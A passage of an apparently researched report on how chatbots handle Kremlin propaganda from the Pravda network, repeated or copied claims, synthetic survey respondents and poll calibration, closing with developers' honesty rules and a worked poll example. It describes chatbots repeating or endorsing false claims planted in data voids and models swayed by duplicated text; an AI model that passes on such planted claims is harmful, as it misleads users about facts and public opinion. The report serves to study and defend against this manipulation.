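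The obscure questions produced 20 of the 34 Pravda citations, NewsGuard's questions produced the other 14, and the three questions about well-known claims produced none. This pattern is the best evidence for the data-void explanation, because a shortage of reliable pages would cause it. However, three questions are too few to show that popular topics are safe.

Audits in 2026 have also reported very different rates. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large only on topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media hardly cover. Each model gave 128 answers about contested or false claims. About 70% of the answers repeated the claim, though many of those also attributed or rebutted it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it and Mistral in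 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers.

The British think tank Demos tested how language models respond to claims from a different source, a fake human rights group set up by the founder of the Wagner mercenary force. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that 16.6% of answers endorsed the group's claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. A further 30.9% discussed the topic without mentioning that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected the claims in some way. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a model that was available only to developers and has since been retired.

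*Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) is by far the largest audit. Greene and Shapiro used software to write questions from both Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine. They report in an article about the study, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), that they used 6,000 questions and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models. Fewer than 10% of answers to the questions written from propaganda agreed with it, and the rate was lower still for the questions written from ordinary news.

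| Audit | Questions | Answers | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 15 false claims, asked in three ways | 450 | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 questions, five of them on obscure details | 416 | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| GDI | Topics known to be data voids | 256 | Repeating the claim, even to rebut it | 70–71% |
| | | | Presenting it as true | 20% and 34% |
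| Demos, reported by Nilsson-Julien | 50 claims from one outlet | – | Endorsing the claim or treating it as legitimate | 16.6% |
| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000, from propaganda and news | Nearly 90,000 | Agreeing with the propaganda | Under 10% |

The choice of questions explains the consistently higher rates in earlier audits better than sample size does. Greene and Shapiro say those audits overstated the problem mainly because they were small, but a small sample can err in either direction. GDI deliberately looked for voids, while most questions about Ukraine concern subjects that newspapers cover. Someone who asks about an obscure village therefore runs a much greater risk than the larger study's average.

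### From facts to opinions

All of these audits tested factual claims, not the percentages that chatbots give for a population's views, so their rates don't measure how often chatbots misreport public opinion.

Data voids are probably more common for opinions than for facts. Pollsters have never asked about most proposals, so a search for what people think of them will find mainly commentary. The government or company concerned can also deny a false claim about a ban, but when an article invents an angry majority, no one can issue a denial on the majority's behalf.

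Repetition also means something different when the subject is opinion. If ten people believe a ban happened because they read the same article, there is one source for the ban, but all ten people believe it. A model should count independent sources to estimate whether something happened, and people to estimate what the public thinks. The Pravda sites add nothing to either count, because they copy their sources and no members of the public are speaking on them.

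### What ten copies are worth

Suppose that n sources estimate the same figure, that their errors average zero and are equally large, and that the errors of any two sources have a correlation of r. If one source has an error variance (average squared error) of v, the variance of the sources' average is:

v × (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

With m independent sources, the variance would be v / m. Setting the two equal and solving for m shows how many independent sources would be as accurate:

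effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Ten sources with a correlation of 0.5 count as 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8 independent sources. Ten copies of one poll have a correlation of 1, so they count as 10 / 10, or one. Chatbots that found the same fabricated poll in several aggregators' tables therefore had, in effect, one source.

| Number of sources | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
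| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1 |

However many sources there are, the effective number can't exceed 1 / r, where r is the correlation between their errors, meaning the fraction of the error variance that the sources share. Suppose that opt-in polls on a topic share an error of typically 3 points, because they attract the same sort of people, and that each poll also has a separate error of typically 3 points. The correlation is then 0.5. One poll is typically off by 4.2 points and the average of ten by 3.1, because averaging removes most of the separate errors but none of the shared one.

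The same reasoning applies to true-or-false claims. Suppose a report is four times as likely to appear if a claim is true as if it is false. Three independent reports multiply the odds that the claim is true by 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, while one report and two copies multiply them by only 4. A copy raises the odds further if the outlet checked the claim first and would have dropped it had it been false.

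The formula also shows how little independent information the small audits provide. NewsGuard collected 30 answers about each claim, and Alyukov and colleagues collected 32 to each question. When they repeated a question to ChatGPT, Copilot or Grok, the verdict changed only 3% to 4% of the time, so many of the answers were near-copies. If answers about the same claim had a correlation of 0.5, NewsGuard's 450 answers would be equivalent to about 29 independent ones, with a margin of error of roughly 17 points. The other study's 416 would be equivalent to about 25, with a margin of roughly 9 points. The difference between 34% and 5% is still too large to be chance, but neither figure is precise.

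### How models treat repeated claims

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) describes early experiments on what makes a single page convincing to a model. The researchers gave models a disputed question, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, with one paragraph supporting "yes" and another supporting "no". They then edited the paragraphs to see which changes made a model more likely to choose the side the edited paragraph supported. Adding scientific references or a neutral tone had little effect or made a paragraph less convincing. Adding a line saying the text was about the question made it substantially more convincing.

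These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the models included GPT-4 and LLaMA-2. Wan and colleagues also didn't show the models each page's web address or date, so although the models judged text by its relevance, the experiment doesn't show whether they would have ignored a known source.

*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) tested whether conflicting evidence makes a model less confident. Confidence tended to fall, but most of the drops were not statistically significant. Only GPT-4o, when it stated its confidence in words, became both less confident and less accurate.

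In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) report the most direct test of repetition. They gave 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed about an invented person, building or event, so the models could not know the answer from training. Each table named an invented source. Most models favoured government agencies, then newspapers, over private individuals and social media users. They also favoured social media accounts with more followers, although follower count is a poor sign of quality because followers can be fake.

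Schuster and colleagues then set a government agency against social media users, and changed how often the users' claim appeared:

| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift in its favour |
|---|---|
| Two users named above one table | 6 points |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30 points |
| Two users, each with an identical table | 34 points |

The models switched to the social media claim when its text appeared twice, even if both copies came from the same user. Adding a second user without repeating the text had little effect. The models therefore responded mostly to repeated text and hardly at all to how many people had made the claim.

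Instructing models to weigh the sources and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues had more success training a small model to answer prompts containing a repeated table the way the original model answered them without the repetition. Combined with an instruction about credibility, this training reduced the effect of repetition by 78% to 79%. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for government sources in one comparison, and that preference grew in the other.

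The models in the experiment had to choose between two answers immediately, without reasoning or searching further, and they were much weaker than today's leading models. A newer model can sometimes recognise copies. GDI asked models whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Claude Sonnet 5 replied that all the reports it had found came from Russian state media quoting the Russian Defence Ministry, and that it could find no independent confirmation. Mistral Large answered the same question eight times, and its answers ranged from saying there was no evidence to stating the capture as fact.

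### How people treat them

People make a similar mistake. In *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), Yousif, Aboody and Keil asked people to read several articles that agreed with one another. Readers were as confident when all the articles relied on one original source as when each relied on a different one, even when they had just said that agreement between independent sources was more believable.

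Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes (2022) qualified this result in *Getting to the source of the illusion of consensus*. They suspected that readers had been unsure whether the different sources were independent. When the experimenters made the independence clear, readers were more confident in a claim from several independent sources than in one repeated from a single source. So people can discount copies if someone shows them which reports are copies. A chatbot that lists five links to the same poll should say so.

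Repetition can also influence people even when it doesn't look like agreement. Schuster and colleagues cite experiments in which people rated a statement as more accurate if they had encountered it just once before. In one of these experiments, from 1992, this familiarity outweighed what people knew about the source's credibility.

### Tracing a claim to its origin

A model with search can reduce the problem by grouping pages before it counts them:

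1. State the claim exactly. For a poll, this means the population, the question, the result and the dates.
2. Follow each page's citations back to whoever did the interviews or saw the event.
3. Group the pages that share an origin. Matching sample sizes, dates and unusual phrases can reveal a copy that has no link.
4. Check whether the different origins are independent. Two polls may share a panel supplier, and two websites may share an owner.
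5. Look for confirmation where it ought to exist, such as a full set of results on the pollster's site.
6. Count the origins and judge the quality of each.

The Sputnik and TASS reports about Volnoye trace back to the Defence Ministry, so they count as one source, and that source has an interest in the claim. Claude found no confirmation from Ukrainian officials or groups that map the front line, the obvious places to look for it. This absence was more informative than the number of reports.

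Deleting duplicates automatically is not a good substitute. Schuster and colleagues point out that it would be hard with real search results, and wrong if it ignored the source. Two agencies that independently reach the same figure may publish nearly the same sentence, and deleting one would discard real confirmation.

Tracing a claim to its source fails most often because pages don't cite anything. If a model can't tell where several pages got a claim, the cautious choice is to count them as one source. This will sometimes undervalue honest local reporting, which may be all that exists in a data void. Citations can also be missing from the chatbot's answer. In GDI's test, Claude Sonnet 5 searched in two ways, and only one produced citations, so the researchers had to read its answers to work out which sources it had used.

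The Pravda network publishes in 47 languages, and translation and paraphrase hide copied text. Numbers, however, usually stay the same in translation. If pages in French and Polish both report a survey of 1,043 people with a result of 61%, they almost certainly describe the same survey. A vague claim such as "most Europeans are tired of the war" has no figures to match across pages.

Some copies reach a model through a respectable site. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia articles and the notes that X users add to correct misleading posts often cited the network. CheckFirst found more than 1,900 links to the network across 44 language versions of Wikipedia. A model that traces a claim only as far as Wikipedia would credit it to Wikipedia instead of the network.

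Sites created by the same operator are the hardest case, because their names and text may not reveal the connection. As with coordinated accounts, the only evidence of a link may come from outside the text, such as shared hosting, ownership or publication times. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) found that some chatbots struggled to recognise Russian state content when other outlets had republished it. CheckFirst publishes statistics for each known Pravda site, so a model can look those sites up, but the network keeps adding new ones.

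Blocking known sites doesn't remove the claims either, because the sources they copied are still online. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. In 34 matched pairs of answers, the list reduced the number of answers that drew on those sites from 30 to 1. But Claude agreed with the false claim in 10 answers from one set and 13 from the other, a difference that could easily be chance.

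## Tests of what models know about public opinion

For most proposals, a search finds no poll, so a model has to estimate opinion from its training text. It can state the percentages (a direct estimate) or play many invented people (persona simulation). Researchers test both methods by comparing their results with surveys of real people. The errors are small on questions that pollsters ask very often and large on most others.

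### Pew's digital twins

In September 2026 Pew Research Center published a test of *digital twins*, simulated respondents built from detailed profiles of real people. The test compared their answers with the results of high-quality polls. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The twins also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal (Chapekis and colleagues, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, 2026).

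Both errors could have the same cause. Suppose that 60% of older people and 40% of younger people support a proposal, and that each twin gives the most likely answer for someone of that age. The simulation would show 100% support among older people and none among younger people, turning a 20-point gap into a 100-point gap. If the two groups are the same size, total support would still be correct at 50%, so a pollster who checked only the total would miss the error.

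Older models showed a similar lack of variety. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee et al. had ChatGPT 3.5 adopt personas and rate each persona's feelings towards social and political groups. The ratings varied far less than those of real people, and the same prompt gave different results over three months.

### Questions that everyone polls, and the rest

Verasight has run a series of tests of simulated survey respondents. It sells access to human respondents and would lose business if simulated ones worked, but it tried to build the strongest simulation it could and reports the questions on which the simulated respondents did well.

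In a simple first test, researchers described 1,500 real respondents to GPT-4o-mini and asked it to predict their answers to three questions. Its estimate of President Trump's approval was only about 4 points off, but errors for some small groups reached 30 points. On a less familiar question, about whether to limit local zoning rules so that builders could add more homes, the model put the wrong side ahead. It also produced almost no "don't know" answers.

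Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, describe a much more elaborate system called THESEUS, which works in four steps:

1. Draw 1,000 adult citizens from census records, each with a real person's age, sex, race, education, income and location.
2. Predict each one's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of the economy and news habits, using statistical models fitted to about 15,000 interviews with Verasight's panel.
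3. Ask GPT-5.4 how likely such a person would be to give each possible answer.
4. Weight the simulated people to match the population and add up the probabilities.

The researchers tested it on 16 questions. The error below is the average difference, in percentage points, between the simulated and surveyed share for each answer:

| Question | Average error |
|---|---|
| Which party's candidate for Congress people would vote for | 1.8 |
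| Approval of Trump | 2.1 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| Deportation policy | 9.2 |
| Likelihood of voting for a third-party candidate | 10.1 |
| The federal budget | 11.0 |
| Awareness of recent events in Venezuela | 12.8 |
| All 16 questions | 6.6 |

To judge these figures, Morris and colleagues repeatedly drew 1,000 people at random from their real interviews and measured how much each sample's results differed from those of the full set. The first two errors in the table were close to the differences produced by this random sampling. Party, ideology and past vote explain over 95% of the variation in the answers to those two questions, and the model had also learned from thousands of published polls on presidential approval. The American operation in Venezuela took place after GPT-5.4's training, so the model had no information about it.

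All 16 questions were about politics, so the results probably overstate how accurate the method is in general. In an earlier Verasight experiment, a simpler system simulated answers to 52 questions on subjects including health care, education and technology, and was wrong by 14.5 points on average.

Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 points to 6.7. If the error had come from chance in choosing whom to simulate, ten times as many people would have cut it to about 2.2 points. The remaining error comes from how the model represents people, and every simulated person shares it.

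Errors were larger within the parties than for the country, at 13.8 points among Democrats, 11.7 among Republicans and 10.4 among independents. The system made Democrats and Republicans too similar by pulling both towards an even split, which is the opposite of the error in Pew's twins. The difference may come from how the answers were produced. A model that picks one answer for each person tends to turn a majority into unanimity, while a model that states probabilities can put them too close to even. A user can't correct for either error without knowing which method produced the figures.

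Having the model reason through a person's profile before answering reduced the average error from about 8.0 points to 6.7. Giving the model more facts about each person helped less reliably. In Verasight's second experiment, providing the most information improved the estimate of voting intentions but worsened the estimate of Trump's approval.

The researchers also asked a model to research each question and estimate the national percentages directly, then moved the simulated result halfway towards that estimate. This helped, especially on recent events, but the model may find an invented poll during its research. If its estimate repeated a fake result that was 10 points off, the simulated result would move 5 points in the same direction, and the reason could not be found in the simulated answers.

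### The 2026 Senate races

Opinion has no official count to check an estimate against, but votes do. Before the 2026 midterms, Verasight simulated 1,000 people in each of 14 states with competitive Senate races, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. It froze the forecasts five weeks before the election, so the model could not have learned the results. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares them with polling averages from the same day:

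| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean | 5.7 points to Republicans | 3.8 points to Republicans |
| Correct winners | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

Without the average lean, the typical error (again the root mean square error) would have been about 6.0 points for the simulated voters and 5.1 for the polls. Most of the simulation's disadvantage therefore came from error in estimating the national mood, and it was nearly as good as the polls at estimating how the states differed. One possible reason for this error is that Verasight had matched the simulated people to the 2024 results, which would have tied them to an electorate more favourable to Republicans.

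That matching also gave the simulation a lot of real information. Part of its accuracy may have come from old election returns instead of the language model, as in 2020, when the previous result plus the national change predicted the states well. With only 14 races, chance could also explain some of the gap between the two methods. The polling averages may also have included Wedgewood's invented polls, which several aggregators still listed at the time.

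The simulated voters in each group usually leaned the same way as those in a large CNN survey of voters, but the differences between the simulated groups were too small. The largest errors were among young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. These groups have weaker ties to a party, so a model has less information for predicting their views.

### Stating percentages or playing respondents

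The Verasight studies don't show whether a model would do better by stating the percentages directly instead of simulating people. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared the two methods on 59 questions about the economy, each with four possible answers, from a September 2019 Pew survey.

They used three pairs of models. Each pair had a *base model*, which has only learned to continue text, and a *post-trained* model, which its developers had trained further to follow instructions and act as an assistant. For the simulation, each model answered every question 100 times in its own words, and another language model sorted the answers into the four options. For the direct estimate, each model stated the percentage it expected for each option.

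The researchers scored the results by *total variation distance*:

distance = ½ × (sum of the differences between the two shares for each answer, ignoring plus and minus signs)

Suppose a survey finds 40% in favour, 45% against and 15% unsure, and a model estimates 50%, 40% and 10%. The differences are 10, 5 and 5 points. The distance is half their total, which is 10 points, or 0.10. This means 10% of the model's estimated responses would have to move to another option to match the survey. The distance ranges from 0, a perfect match, to 1, the worst possible score.

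These are the average distances for the general public:

| Model | Playing respondents | Stating percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.237 | 0.194 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 0.447 | 0.193 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.236 | 0.235 |
| Olmo 3 7B, post-trained | 0.290 | 0.175 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.253 | 0.206 |
| Olmo 3 32B, post-trained | 0.429 | 0.170 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.130 |
| Guessing 25% for every answer | 0.251 | 0.251 |

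When they played respondents, all three post-trained models did worse than guessing 25% for every answer. When the same models stated percentages, they all beat that guess. The base models were better at playing respondents, but by this measure they were at best slightly better than the guess.

The post-trained models failed at the simulation because their answers were too alike. Pairs of their answers shared 8 to 14 times as many two-word phrases as pairs from the base models, even though the researchers used a setting that makes output more random. A model may correctly estimate that 60% of people would call the economy fair when asked for the percentage, but still produce the answer "fair" nearly every time it simulates a respondent.

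Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model always remains the assistant, so it produces an assistant's impression of a respondent. They acknowledge a simpler explanation, that post-training may just make output less varied. Either explanation is a reason to ask a chatbot for the percentages directly.

The differences between simulated groups followed the same pattern. Post-trained models made the differences between groups such as Democrats and very conservative people about twice as large as in the real survey, while base models made them about 70% of the real size. The doubling resembles what Pew found with its twins.

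The sorting step adds some uncertainty, since the sorting model agreed with a human annotator on only 74% of a sample of answers. But base models also did better in a check that needed no sorting, which was run on the Qwen models. The larger limitation is that the experiment covered only one subject in one country and three pairs of fairly small models. Developers of the leading models do not release the base versions, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison on those models.

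### How good is a distance of 0.142?

Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate model at stating percentages. Averaged over the general public and six groups, such as Republicans and Protestants, its distance was 0.142, compared with 0.271 for guessing 25% for every answer. This means it assigned about 14% of responses to the wrong answer, roughly half as many as guessing did. Each question had four answers, so its average error was 7.1 percentage points per answer.

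For the general public alone, the error was 6.5 points per answer. THESEUS, which needed 15,000 interviews and 1,000 simulated people, had an error of 6.6 points. These results give little reason to prefer a complicated simulation to a single request for percentages, but they don't prove that the methods are equally good, because the two tests used different questions and models.

If the public splits 50%, 25%, 15% and 10% on a question, a random sample of 25 people will be about 0.13 from the truth on average, the same as Claude's distance for the general public. This is consistent with the direct estimates on newer polls that Bang, Kim and colleagues tested, which were about as accurate as random samples of 7 to 49 people.

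Total variation distance counts all wrong answers equally, although confusing "very good" with "good" is a smaller mistake than confusing it with "poor". Grief-Albert and colleagues therefore also used the *Wasserstein distance*, the average number of positions the answers have to move along the scale. Moving 10% of the answers by one position gives 0.1, and by three positions gives 0.3. Claude's Wasserstein distance for the general public was 0.245, 55% lower than the 0.547 for the even guess. Its total variation distance was 48% lower, which suggests that many of its mistakes were between neighbouring answers.

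Before calculating either distance, the researchers removed people who refused to answer, so the scores don't measure how well the models estimate refusals. People without a view can make up more than a quarter of the public, as in the net neutrality poll, and Verasight's first simulation left out almost all such people.

### Training on surveys

Developers can also train a model on survey results. Suh and colleagues did so in *Language model fine-tuning on scaled survey data for predicting distributions of public opinions* (2025), using a data set called SubPOP, and the trained models predicted answers to new survey questions more accurately. This training teaches the model how opinions usually divide, which can help when a new question resembles old ones. But Morris and colleagues point out that for a new event, someone would first have to run a real survey to supply the training data,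 which would leave little need for the simulation.

The benefit of training on surveys may also be limited to predicting surveys. Models trained on surveys did worse on MindVote, a benchmark built from polls that users had posted on social media. This need not be a fault, because people who vote in a Reddit poll are self-selected, and a model that has learned what a national sample thinks should get their answers wrong. The result mainly shows that developers have to decide which population a model should predict before choosing its training data.

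### Memory, old opinions and flawed surveys

A good score on an old poll may mean only that the model has read the result. The Pew survey behind the 0.142 dates from 2019, so its findings were available long before Claude Opus 4.6 was trained. Verasight makes the same criticism of its own earlier work, saying that such a test "cannot separate modelling skill from memory."

A user who wants to know what Americans thought about inequality in 2019 benefits if the model remembers the poll. But a score that reflects memory is little evidence of how accurate the model would be on questions no pollster has asked. Testing the model on polls taken after its training, as in the Senate forecasts, gives the fairest estimate of its accuracy on new questions.

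Remembered figures also go out of date. Suppose support for a tax was 60% in 2019 and is 50% now. A model that recalls the old figure scores perfectly on the 2019 survey but overstates current support by 10 points, while a model that has learned the current figure appears to be 10 points wrong. Most opinions move more slowly than this, but a developer who selected models by their scores on old surveys would tend to choose the ones that best recall old results.

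The survey used for comparison may also be wrong. Pew Research Center (2023) measures the error of a poll against facts known from better sources. For example, Trump won 47% of the vote in 2020, so a survey that puts his share at 42% has an error of −5 points. There is no official figure for public opinion about inequality, so the best available reference is another survey, and any error in it becomes an error in the model's score.

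An opt-in poll that put Holocaust denial among young Americans at 20% shows how misleading it could be to score models against such polls. A model that answered 3%, the figure from Pew's random-sample panel, would appear to be wrong by 17 points. A model that answered 20% would score perfectly by reproducing what were probably bogus answers, and training on the poll would teach a model to reproduce them.

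Less severe flaws also matter because the errors being studied are only a few points. In Mercer's opt-in survey, listing an answer first instead of last raised its share by an average of 7 points, about the same as THESEUS's average error.

Another weakness of the reference for THESEUS is that Verasight calculated the "real" percentages from the same 15,000 interviews it used to give the simulated people their party and ideology. The model never saw the answers to the 16 test questions. But if, for example, the panel contains too many people who follow politics closely, the simulated people could inherit that imbalance, and a comparison with the panel would not reveal it. The figures measure how closely the simulated people match Verasight's panel, and they may match the public less closely.

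A study with the opposite commercial interest found that simulated data captured "central tendencies similar to real respondents". One of its leaders, Ben Warner, works for Electric Twin, which sells synthetic audiences. The study also compared several platforms that supply human respondents. The platforms' estimates of voting differed by 10 to 20 points even though they used the same questions and quotas, according to Research Live's *Synthetic surveys comparable to traditional research, finds study*.

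If human samples differ that much, a simulation that is 7 points from one sample could be closer to the truth than another sample is. But these samples are a low standard for a simulation to meet, because the researchers traced most of the differences between them to who was on each platform. A simulation can also match a sample's average while making the large group errors that Pew and Verasight found, since errors in different groups can cancel out. Comparing simulations with random-sample surveys, group by group, would better measure what a model knows.

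### Whether the stated confidence is right

A model's estimate can be off by 2 points or by 13, so a user needs to know how large an error to expect. The model can indicate this by giving a range, such as "between 50% and 60%, with 90% confidence". A model is well *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that its 90% ranges contain the survey result nine times in ten.

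Testing calibration takes many questions. On a 20-question test, a perfectly calibrated model would have about a 13% chance of getting 16 or fewer results inside its 90% ranges, so a score of 16 would be weak evidence of overconfidence. With 100 questions, a score of 80 would be strong evidence. The ranges also have to be reasonably narrow, because a model that always answered "between 0% and 100%" would never be wrong.

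Cerina and Duch made this check for their Twitter-based election estimates, whose 90% ranges were too narrow. Grief-Albert and colleagues use the term more loosely when they describe the percentages from post-trained models as "well-calibrated". They asked for one set of percentages per question, without a range, and measured how close it came to the survey.

The THESEUS results suggest how wide the range around a simulated estimate should be. If the errors follow a bell curve, an average error of 6.6 points means that a 90% range has to extend nearly 14 points on either side of the estimate. A pollster who interviewed 1,000 randomly chosen people would report a 90% margin of about 2.6 points. If researchers used that margin for a simulation of 1,000 people, the range would contain the survey result only about a quarter of the time.

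Using a single width for every question would also hide differences between questions. By the same calculation, a range of 14 points either side would almost always contain the result on questions like Trump's approval, where 4 or 5 points would be enough, but only about 60% of the time on questions like the one about Venezuela. The model's ranges could contain the result nine times in ten overall and still be badly overconfident on new subjects, where users have no poll to check them against. A useful test of calibration would therefore score familiar and unfamiliar questions separately.

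### Measuring the effect of synthetic text

These benchmarks measure an estimate's total error, but not how much of it comes from fake text. A model might be 7 points wrong because it learned from invented comments, because real posters are unrepresentative, or because it generalised badly from good polls.

In an early study, *Language Models Trained on Media Diets Can Predict Public Opinion* (Chu and colleagues, 2023), researchers further trained language models on text from particular news sources, including television and radio. The models' answers helped predict how those sources' audiences had answered surveys about COVID-19 and consumer confidence. The text a model was most recently trained on can therefore change the opinions it attributes to people.

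Chu and colleagues used large amounts of genuine news, so their result doesn't show that a small number of fake comments would have a similar effect. News also influences the people who watch or read it, so a change in the model's estimate could reflect a real difference in opinion, whereas fake comments that nobody reads change the text without affecting public opinion.

A direct test would need to control the share of fake comments. Researchers could invent a local proposal, so that no model could remember a poll about it, and write 900 comments to stand in for genuine ones, with 40% in favour. They would ask the model to estimate the level of support, then add 100 synthetic comments, all in favour, and ask again. A simple count would put support at 40% before the addition and 46% after it, by the mixture equation from the first section.

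If the model's estimate rose by 6 points, it would be treating the fake comments like any others. A smaller rise would suggest that it had discounted some of them, and a larger rise would suggest that they were unusually persuasive. Repeating the test with 100 extra comments from real supporters would show whether the model could distinguish real comments from fake ones or had discounted all comments from that side.

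The researchers would have to run this test twice, once with the comments in the model's prompt and once with them in its training data. Schuster, Gautam and Markert's experiments on repeated claims suggest that comments in the prompt could have a large effect. However, their models chose between two factual claims, and a model estimating opinion might respond differently.

The effect through training is harder to predict. A hundred fake comments are a tiny part of a large model's training text, but they could be most of what that text contains about a small proposal. On presidential approval, thousands of genuine polls would outweigh them. The fake comments are therefore likely to matter most on questions that are rarely polled, where the model's estimates are already worst.

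## How a model should word, cite and limit its answer

Whether or not a model finds a poll, it has to decide what to tell the user. The companies that train models publish general rules about honesty and evidence, but these rules leave most of that decision open.

### What developers have published

The current version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models, dates from 29 October 2026 and has five core values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is honesty and transparency, which includes the model being truthful about its uncertainty (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Models should also approach questions objectively by default. A user can ask for one side's view, but the model should not infer that preference from what it thinks the user wants to hear. Someone who seems to hope that the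 public agrees with them should therefore get the same percentages as anyone else.

Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a model asked whether euthanasia should be legal should describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side. Where there are several viewpoints, it should give each one attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". To do that, a model needs some idea of how many people hold each view. Fake posts that make a minority view look like the majority view could therefore bias the answer, even if the user never asked about public opinion.

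That version also includes an example in which a user asks how scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test, differ by ethnicity and parents' education. In the approved answer, the model searches the web and reports the College Board's 2024 figures with a citation. OpenAI counts a refusal as a violation. The example is a good guide to reporting a sound figure, but it doesn't show how to handle one of doubtful origin.

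OpenAI's rule on uncertainty may be easy to override. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists "Express uncertainty" among the guidelines of an early 2025 version. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that guidelines are still weak defaults that context can override. If a company builds an app on the model and asks for short, confident answers, the model may drop the warning about a weak poll first. Mowshowitz also reports that OpenAI now lists manipulation by third parties as a source of risk, which he takes to mean harmful instructions from outsiders. A fabricated poll contains no instructions, so it may fall outside that category.

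Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., January 2026), which says Claude should express exactly as much confidence as it has, even when official bodies take a different position. It calls deliberately vague answers "epistemic cowardice" and discourages needless caveats. It also says Claude must not mislead people through selective emphasis or technically true statements. By that standard, "61% support it in a recent poll" could be deceptive if Claude knew, but didn't mention, that the respondents had volunteered for a reward.

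Anthropic also tells Claude to judge search results critically and to be sceptical of "low-quality or unreliable websites". This would have helped little against Wedgewood's polls, because they reached chatbots through well-known aggregators. Askell and Carlsmith mention that Anthropic might add advice on weighing search results of differing reliability.

None of these rules mentions polls or faked public opinion, and both companies admit that their models do not always follow the rules. In OpenAI's own tests, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance with the Model Spec.

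Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to fixed rules. They make an exception where mistakes are very costly, where judgement is unreliable, or where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. The last condition applies to public opinion, because anyone who learns what persuades a model can manufacture it. That is a reason for a few firm rules, which are proposals based on the earlier cases and not either company's policy:

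- Give the recruitment method with any percentage from a poll.
- Never present a share of posts or comments as a share of the public.
- Search for a withdrawal before quoting a poll.
- Label the model's own estimate as an estimate.

Judgement can settle the rest, including how wide a range to give and which details to leave out.

### One question, three sources

Suppose a user asks, "Do people in Marland want free buses?" Marland is an invented country. A search finds three sources from September 2026, including two polls that asked adults whether they supported making local bus travel free for everyone.

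| Source | In favour | Against | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-sample poll of 1,000 adults | 54% | 34% | 12% |
| Opt-in poll of 2,000 adults | 61% | 29% | 10% |
| 4,000 social media posts | 85% | 15% | – |

Pooling all 7,000 answers and posts would put support at 74%, with a margin of error of 1 point according to the usual formula. The posts would dominate the result because there are more of them. Averaging the three percentages equally would give 67%, which is no easier to justify.

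It is simpler and clearer to report the best poll than to average all three sources, though a statistician might object that even weak evidence deserves some weight. If the sources' errors are unrelated and as likely to be too high as too low, the best weights are proportional to 1 / (typical error)². Suppose the typical errors are 3 points for the random-sample poll, 7 for the opt-in poll and 30 for the posts. The weights are then 84%, 15% and 1%, and the average is 55%. This is only a point above the random-sample poll, and the difference depends on guesses about errors that a user can't check. Averaging would make sense if there were two random-sample polls with the same question.

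The weaker sources are still useful. The opt-in poll also shows more supporters than opponents. The posts show which arguments people make and perhaps which groups are campaigning, but their 85% support figure is weak evidence of public opinion. If the random-sample poll is right, supporters writing about 3.6 times as many posts per person as opponents would explain the gap between the poll and the posts without any fakes. Fakes alone would have to make up about 61% of the posts to explain it, even if all of them were favourable.

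The range should come from the random-sample poll. Its margin of error is 3 points, but total errors are typically about twice what the margin implies, so a sensible range is 6 points either side, or 48% to 60%. A majority is likely but not certain. The 20-point lead over opponents is more secure, because its margin is about 5.5 points, or 11 after doubling.

The model could answer:

> Most adults in Marland probably support making local bus travel free for everyone. In a September 2026 poll, 54% supported it, 34% opposed it and 12% were unsure. True support is likely to be between 48% and 60%, so it may fall just short of a majority. The Marland Institute for Social Research (link to its report) interviewed 1,000 adults chosen at random from the national address list. The question did not mention the cost.

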